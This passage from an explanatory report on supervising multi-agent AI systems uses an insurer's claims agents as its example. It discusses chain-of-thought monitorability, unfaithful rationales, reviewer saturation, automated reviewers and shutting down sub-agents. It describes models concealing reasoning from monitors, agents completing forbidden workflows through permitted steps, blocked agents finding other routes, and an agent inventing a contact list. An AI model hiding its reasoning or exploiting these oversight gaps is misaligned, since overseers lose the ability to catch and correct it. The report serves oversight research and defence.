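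Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although keeping this up over tens of thousands of words is still hard for them. The institute's tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave things out unprompted. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

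OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers an explanation for the trend. Better text prediction and some design changes can let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

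Developers can counter this trend through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This helped in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. An insurer that rents its model cannot add this stage itself, but it can prefer a vendor that does.

Choosing between two of the insurer's repair-quote agents would take a person a minute or two. Mathematics problems are an imperfect comparison, but they suggest that a current model can probably make a decision that short easily without writing anything down. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to expose a long, complicated fraud by an agent than to show why the coordinator preferred A to B.

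### What changes when agents come from outside

The discussion so far assumes that the insurer can read its agents' reasoning. It cannot read the repair-quote agent's reasoning, because A2A does not require the outside firm to reveal it. If the firm rents its model, it may not have the reasoning either, since some vendors give customers only summaries. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes GPT-6 Astra's documentation as reporting that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated tasks during UK AISI's tests. The insurer's contract can require the firm to keep whatever it receives, but the firm cannot hand over text the vendor never provided.

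A justification can also lose important conditions when another agent summarizes it. Suppose the repair-quote agent reports, "About €9,000 if the storm caused all of the damage, which I could not tell from the photographs." The coordinator's summary for the claims handler might read, "An independent estimate confirms €9,000." The summary repeats the number correctly but omits the condition that would have prevented the overpayment. If each retelling kept such a condition four times out of five, only about half would survive three retellings ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and fewer would survive a longer delegation chain. The insurer can avoid this loss by attaching the agent's original report to the summary, so that the handler reads the condition in the agent's own words.

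The coordinator's reason for choosing an outside agent may also just repeat the agent card. If the card claims "industry-leading accuracy" and the coordinator has never seen the agent's results, then "I chose it for its accuracy" presents the provider's advertisement as the insurer's own judgement. The reason may be faithful, because the advertisement did decide the choice, but it is no evidence that the agent is accurate. An engineer can test for copying by replacing the card's accuracy claim with a claim about speed. If the coordinator's reason changes from accuracy to speed while the agent stays the same, the reason came from the card.

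A reason the coordinator gives when it makes a choice, stored with the log, is better evidence than one it gives later, although the stored reason may have been unfaithful from the start. If the head of claims asks on day 75 about a choice made on day 50, the coordinator does not look back at its earlier processing. It reads whatever records the harness puts into its context and writes a new explanation that fits them. By then the policy checker has left the system, and the fraud scorer might have been updated again.

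Reid and colleagues say that messages between agents may drift until people can no longer follow them. They also point out that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. An insurer could require agents to exchange fixed fields and ordinary sentences, but from day 30 it would need the outside firm's agreement.

### Structured rationales

Many of these weaknesses come from free prose, in which a model decides what to mention. A structured rationale is a form with set fields. For the choice between agents A and B, it might look like this:

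| Field | Example entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Get one repair estimate for the insurer; no authority to pay | Authorisation software |
| Alternatives | Agents A and B, with versions and cards, in the order listed | Harness |
| Constraints checked | No bank details in the files: passed. Agent covers slate roofs: passed for A, failed for B | Rule-checking software |
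| Measured results | Typical error on 200 old claims: 6% for A, 9% for B | Test records |
| Stated reason | "A covers slate roofs and makes smaller errors" | Coordinator's model |

The last column matters more than the fields. Ordinary software fills in the first four fields from observable facts, so an auditor can check them without trusting the model. If the model filled in the whole form, "constraints checked: passed" would be one more unverified claim, and its official look might make people less likely to question it.

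Organizing a report into fields does not add information to it. Xu and colleagues' readers answered 45.2% of the questions when given only a structured summary, compared with 52.0% when given the ordinary reports. The summaries were less than half as long as the reports, so the comparison is weak evidence against structure itself, but it is a reason not to replace a full report with a short form.

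The form also doesn't make the stated reason more reliable. Rule-checking software may have recorded that B failed a constraint, but the coordinator may have chosen A because it was listed first. The swap test is still necessary, though the form makes it easier by preserving both cards and their order.

The insurer can remove this doubt if software makes the choice by a fixed rule. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, describes such a design. Software sorts requests into 30 types using a large public collection of comparisons between models. For each model $m$ and type $c$, it calculates the share of comparisons that the model won, $w_{m,c}$, and sends a new request to the model with the highest share:

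$$m^* = \arg\max_m \, w_{m,c}.$$

The system also calculates how often comparisons of that type ended in a tie. If the rate is above a set threshold, it takes extra precautions, such as asking the user a question or having a second model check the answer. The user sees the type, the scores and the precautions, and can correct the type. The system logs the choice.

The explanation "it had the best score for this type of task" is then faithful by construction, because the software used that score to choose. Swapping the order of two listings can change the choice only if their scores are equal. The scores may still be poor evidence, for example because people preferred a well-written answer to a correct one. Gu found that the task types help to predict which model wins, but did not test whether people who see the scores delegate better. The paper warns that a high score can lead users to rely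 on a model too much.

A rule that picks the agent with the smallest error also needs a new score whenever an agent is added or updated. The repair-quote agent has no score when it joins on day 30, and after an update its old score describes a different program. The insurer could produce a score by running old claims through each new version, but until then the coordinator has to rely on reading descriptions. The rule also can't cover everything a coordinator does. Explaining why a claim is unusual, for example, takes free prose.

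Solozobov proposes a fuller record with six groups of properties: the context of a decision, its logic, its boundaries with other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and protected time records. He argues that many existing logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. The insurer might be able to reproduce the payment on day 52 exactly, including the €9,000 amount and the score of 0.42, but have no record of whether anyone had considered that a matching invoice is a poor test of what the storm damaged.

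Solozobov points out that a record in the group for human overrides cannot distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one. If the form shows that a claims handler approved a payment at 14:03, the insurer knows that she had the chance to stop it, but the entry would look the same whether she had studied the photographs for ten minutes or clicked the button without opening the file.

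## Human supervision when the number of agents grows

How carefully people supervise agents depends partly on how much work the agents send them. A claims handler with forty other requests waiting, for example, may approve a payment without opening the file. A change in the set of agents can suddenly increase or reduce this workload.

### Four points at which people can supervise

The insurer's staff can approve an agent's admission to the system, approve single actions such as a payment, watch the system while it runs, and review its work afterwards. Each kind of membership change makes these tasks harder in a different way:

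| | Agent added | Agent updated | Agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving admission | Someone has to test the newcomer with the others | Staff may skip it because the name is the same | Staff may skip it because nothing new arrives |
| Approving single actions | More requests | Reviewers' habits fit the old version | People may have to take over the agent's checks |
| Watching live | More messages and new routes | What counts as a normal score changes | A missing step sets off no alarm |
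| Reviewing afterwards | Another company may hold part of the record | The reviewer needs to know the version | The agent's records may be gone |

Adding an agent adds most to the work of approving individual actions, because staff test the agent once but check its output every day. Updating an agent mainly makes it harder to control which agents are admitted, since the owner can change the program without anyone asking for approval. Removing an agent is hardest for the staff who monitor the system live, because they have to notice that something has stopped happening.

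Updates also make reviewers' experience outdated. By day 45, a handler may have learned to discount high fraud scores for old roofs because the previous fraud scorer exaggerated them. If she keeps doing this with the new version, she will dismiss scores she should take seriously.

### Saturation: ten hours of review in a day

Reid and colleagues use "saturation" to mean that agents act faster, and in greater volume, than people can review. The insurer can reach saturation even if the number of claims doesn't increase.

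Before day 30, 5% of the 400 daily claims need a full review of 12 minutes. The repair-quote agent then adds a 3-minute check of its estimate on 30% of claims:

$$400 \times 0.05 \times 12 = 240 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 400 \times 0.30 \times 3 = 360 \text{ minutes}.$$

The review workload rises from 4 hours a day to 10, which is more than one reviewer can do. The new check takes a quarter as long as a full review, but it applies to six times as many claims.

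If the reviewer works eight hours, the insurer is two hours short of review time every day. She could leave 40 checks undone each day, creating a backlog of 400 after ten days, or spend two minutes on each check instead of three. Shorter checks are harder to notice than a backlog because every estimate still gets an approval and the log looks complete. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can last a long time before any failure reveals it.

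Removing an agent can add even more work. If staff had to look up cover by hand after day 60, at two minutes per claim, this would take more than 13 hours a day. An agent can also reduce the work, for example by preparing the files for the full reviews. The insurer should estimate the review time for each change before making it.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of whole plans. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although rejecting a plan can also be a way of asking for changes.

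Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start. The insurer's reviewer would have 120 estimates to check every day, more than twice the 50 requests after which few testers refused the command.

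People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving steps to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors they missed.

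Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request had not made clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi review research on this bias and argue that extended use of AI also weakens the skills that supervision requires. A handler who only approves estimates may gradually lose the ability to price a roof herself. The review draws on studies of many kinds of automation, so the size of this effect for agents remains uncertain.

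In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a fault when an automatic check failed. When the code was wrong but passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed it, and others misread evidence of it. The insurer's overpayment on day 52 was also a silent fault, because no agent reported an error.

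### Illegibility: when no single record shows how a decision arose

Reid and colleagues describe a second failure, illegibility, which can occur even when a reviewer has plenty of time. Each agent's log may be clear, but the reasons for a decision are spread across several agents' contexts and the messages between them, so the reviewer has to piece them together herself.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the two steps.

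Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
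| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking the steps gave a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either layout.

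The fullest displays took about twice as long as the short description, so a display that reduces illegibility can make saturation worse. If a better display added one minute to each of the insurer's 120 estimate checks, the checks would take two more hours a day.

A clearer view of an agent's work can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer despite the supervision. The researchers then designed a display that helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer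 often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent live had to divide their attention between its written plan and its actions on a website, and they overlooked manipulative designs away from the agent's path. Someone supervising an insurer's five worker agents live would have more to watch.

Reid and colleagues recommend a graph of how information flows between agents, and a readable form for each handover that states the task, sender, receiver and relevant context. For the payment on day 52, such a graph would show the estimate and the fraud score both going into the coordinator's decision. A reviewer would notice that a check for ordinary wear was missing only if they knew to expect one. The insurer could display the expected steps next to the actual ones, so that after day 60 the missing policy checker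 would appear as a gap.

Drawing the graph also takes work, because someone has to infer the connections. Nian and colleagues observe that current traces record what each step did but not what it relied on. The repair-quote agent would still appear in the graph as a single box.

### Sorting by risk, limiting the load and planting errors

The insurer can reduce the load by reviewing only the riskier cases. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and having people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar, uncertain or high-impact. If a third of the 120 estimates are above €5,000 and the insurer checks only those, the estimate checks take two hours and the whole day's review takes six.

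If 5% of the 80 estimates nobody checks are €300 too high, the insurer loses about €1,200 a day. It could check eight of them at random each day, which would take 24 minutes and should find an error every two or three days. Sorting by risk saves the least time just after an agent is added or updated, because all of that agent's output is unfamiliar at first.

Letting users write the sorting rules can reduce the number of approval requests but let more overreach through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants were asked to approve each action, while others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of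 requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Being asked less often did not make participants more careful. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

A second remedy is to limit each reviewer's load. Reid and colleagues propose that when the work exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. After her four hours of full reviews, the insurer's reviewer has time for 80 estimate checks, so the coordinator could use the repair-quote agent on only 20% of claims until the insurer hires someone else. The limit means paying more wages or making customers wait, but the insurer can see this before it admits the agent.

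Planted errors measure whether reviews work. The insurer could add two wrong estimates a day to the reviewer's queue, which would take her six minutes to check, and make sure that neither leads to a payment. If she caught 42 of 60 in a month, her detection rate would be 70%, give or take about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop but not a small one. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches every obvious error, such as a €90,000 estimate for a garden shed, may still miss a subtle one, such as a plausible price for the wrong kind of tile.

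To preserve reviewers' skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, reviewer rotation and deliberate pauses for thought. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people. The insurer could have its reviewer decide two of the 20 full reviews each day before she sees the coordinator's recommendation. This would also show how often her judgement differs from the system's.

### Automated reviewers and their blind spots

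A model can review requests without fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of planted commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have helped very little in that test. The testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all the dangerous commands. The testers' overall detection rate was much higher than 5%, which suggests that some commands were hard for both the testers and the reviewer.

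The result is less impressive for actions that agents attempted on their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic does not consider the tool a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes work.

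It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At 30 tool calls per claim, the insurer would get 48 false alarms a day. A person spending three minutes on each would need almost two and a half hours. Anthropic avoids most of this work by telling the agent that its action was blocked, after which the agent usually finds another way. A person is involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, another maker of coding software, reports that its automated reviewer interrupts users at least once in about 7% of chats.

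Delegation needs extra checks because a sub-agent receives the coordinator's instruction as if it came from the user. A reviewer that looks only at the sub-agent's work may therefore treat everything as authorised. Anthropic's reviewer examines the task when the coordinator hands it over, and the sub-agent's full history of actions when the result comes back. The insurer could do the first check for the repair-quote agent, but only the outside firm has the history needed for the second.

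Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an automated reviewer can also share the blind spots of the agent it checks when both use the same model, information and goal. The reviewer needs different evidence as well as a different model. On day 52, a reviewer that received only the estimate, the invoice and the fraud score would probably have approved the payment too. Using another company's model might not have helped, because the evidence of wear was in the photographs.

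Anthropic's reviewer does not read the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. Hossain and colleagues instead built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions reduced the share of attacks that caused a forbidden effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. A monitor like this might have detected the doctor's letter being sent to the outside firm, but not the wrong payment, because the payment broke no rule about data.

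Somebody can update the automated reviewer too, so the insurer should repeat the planted-error test after each new version.

### Stopping an agent and everything it started

Noticing a problem helps only if someone can stop it. If the insurer's 400 claims arrive evenly over eight hours and a reviewer takes 30 minutes to recognise a fault, 25 more claims go through in the meantime. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, undo actions that are still pending and switch the work to people. Holding payments for a few hours would give the reviewer time to use that authority, but honest customers would have to wait.

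An agent that has to be shut down may have started others, as when the fraud scorer launches three sub-agents to search old claims. A shutdown signal can reach the sub-agents only if the system has recorded which agent started them, and one that is waiting for a slow database may not respond. Withdrawing their permissions first is safer because it works even if they don't respond. An expiry time also helps, but each sub-agent should inherit its parent's deadline. If every new agent got its own ten minutes, a chain of them could run indefinitely. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how many sub-agents can run at once.

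Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause errors. If the payment agent has sent a transfer but not recorded it, restarting the agent might send the money again. The insurer therefore needs a rule for unfinished claims, such as checking them against the bank's records before restarting the system.

Only the firm that runs the repair-quote agent, or whoever provides the firm's computers, can shut down the agent, and the firm may depend on subcontractors to stop their own agents. The insurer can stop sending the agent work, cancel any access it has granted, ignore new estimates and ask the firm to cancel running tasks.

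The contract can therefore name a person at the firm who must respond within, say, 15 minutes, and require the firm to stop any sub-agents and confirm that they have stopped. The two companies should rehearse this before an emergency. On a shared marketplace, the operator may be able to suspend an agent for everyone. In the public experiment with the invented contact list, the operator banned the agent that had made up the list, but only after months of similar behaviour, and the ban applied only to the operator's own platform.

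### Is less supervision the purpose of agents?

A reasonable objection to all these checks is that people use agents to avoid supervising every step. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant felt that following an agent too closely made them a maintainer of AI instead of someone who benefits from it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

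Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on approvals supports this. A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven provides little protection, and her approval may give others a false sense of security.

Shi and DiFranzo accept that less step-by-step supervision is part of what makes agents useful, but argue that the surrounding infrastructure must then do the work that people did before. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems to see which parts of that infrastructure the authors clearly described:

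| Part of the infrastructure | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

These counts show that a company choosing an agent can more easily find out how the agent records its actions than how anyone can correct them. They do not show how many real systems lack controls, because one person did most of the coding and a system may have controls that its documents do not mention.

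In both views, approving every step is a poor form of supervision. They differ on what must be in place before people stop doing it, and for an open system Shi and DiFranzo have the stronger case. Anthropic's experienced users learned when to intervene by working with one product in a field where they can often test the result. The insurer's reviewer has less chance to learn, because the agents change three times in two months and a wrong payment may look exactly like a right one. The insurer could reasonably drop approvals for reading files and looking up policies now, but it should keep them for large payments and new transfers of customer data until it has tested the controls that would replace them.
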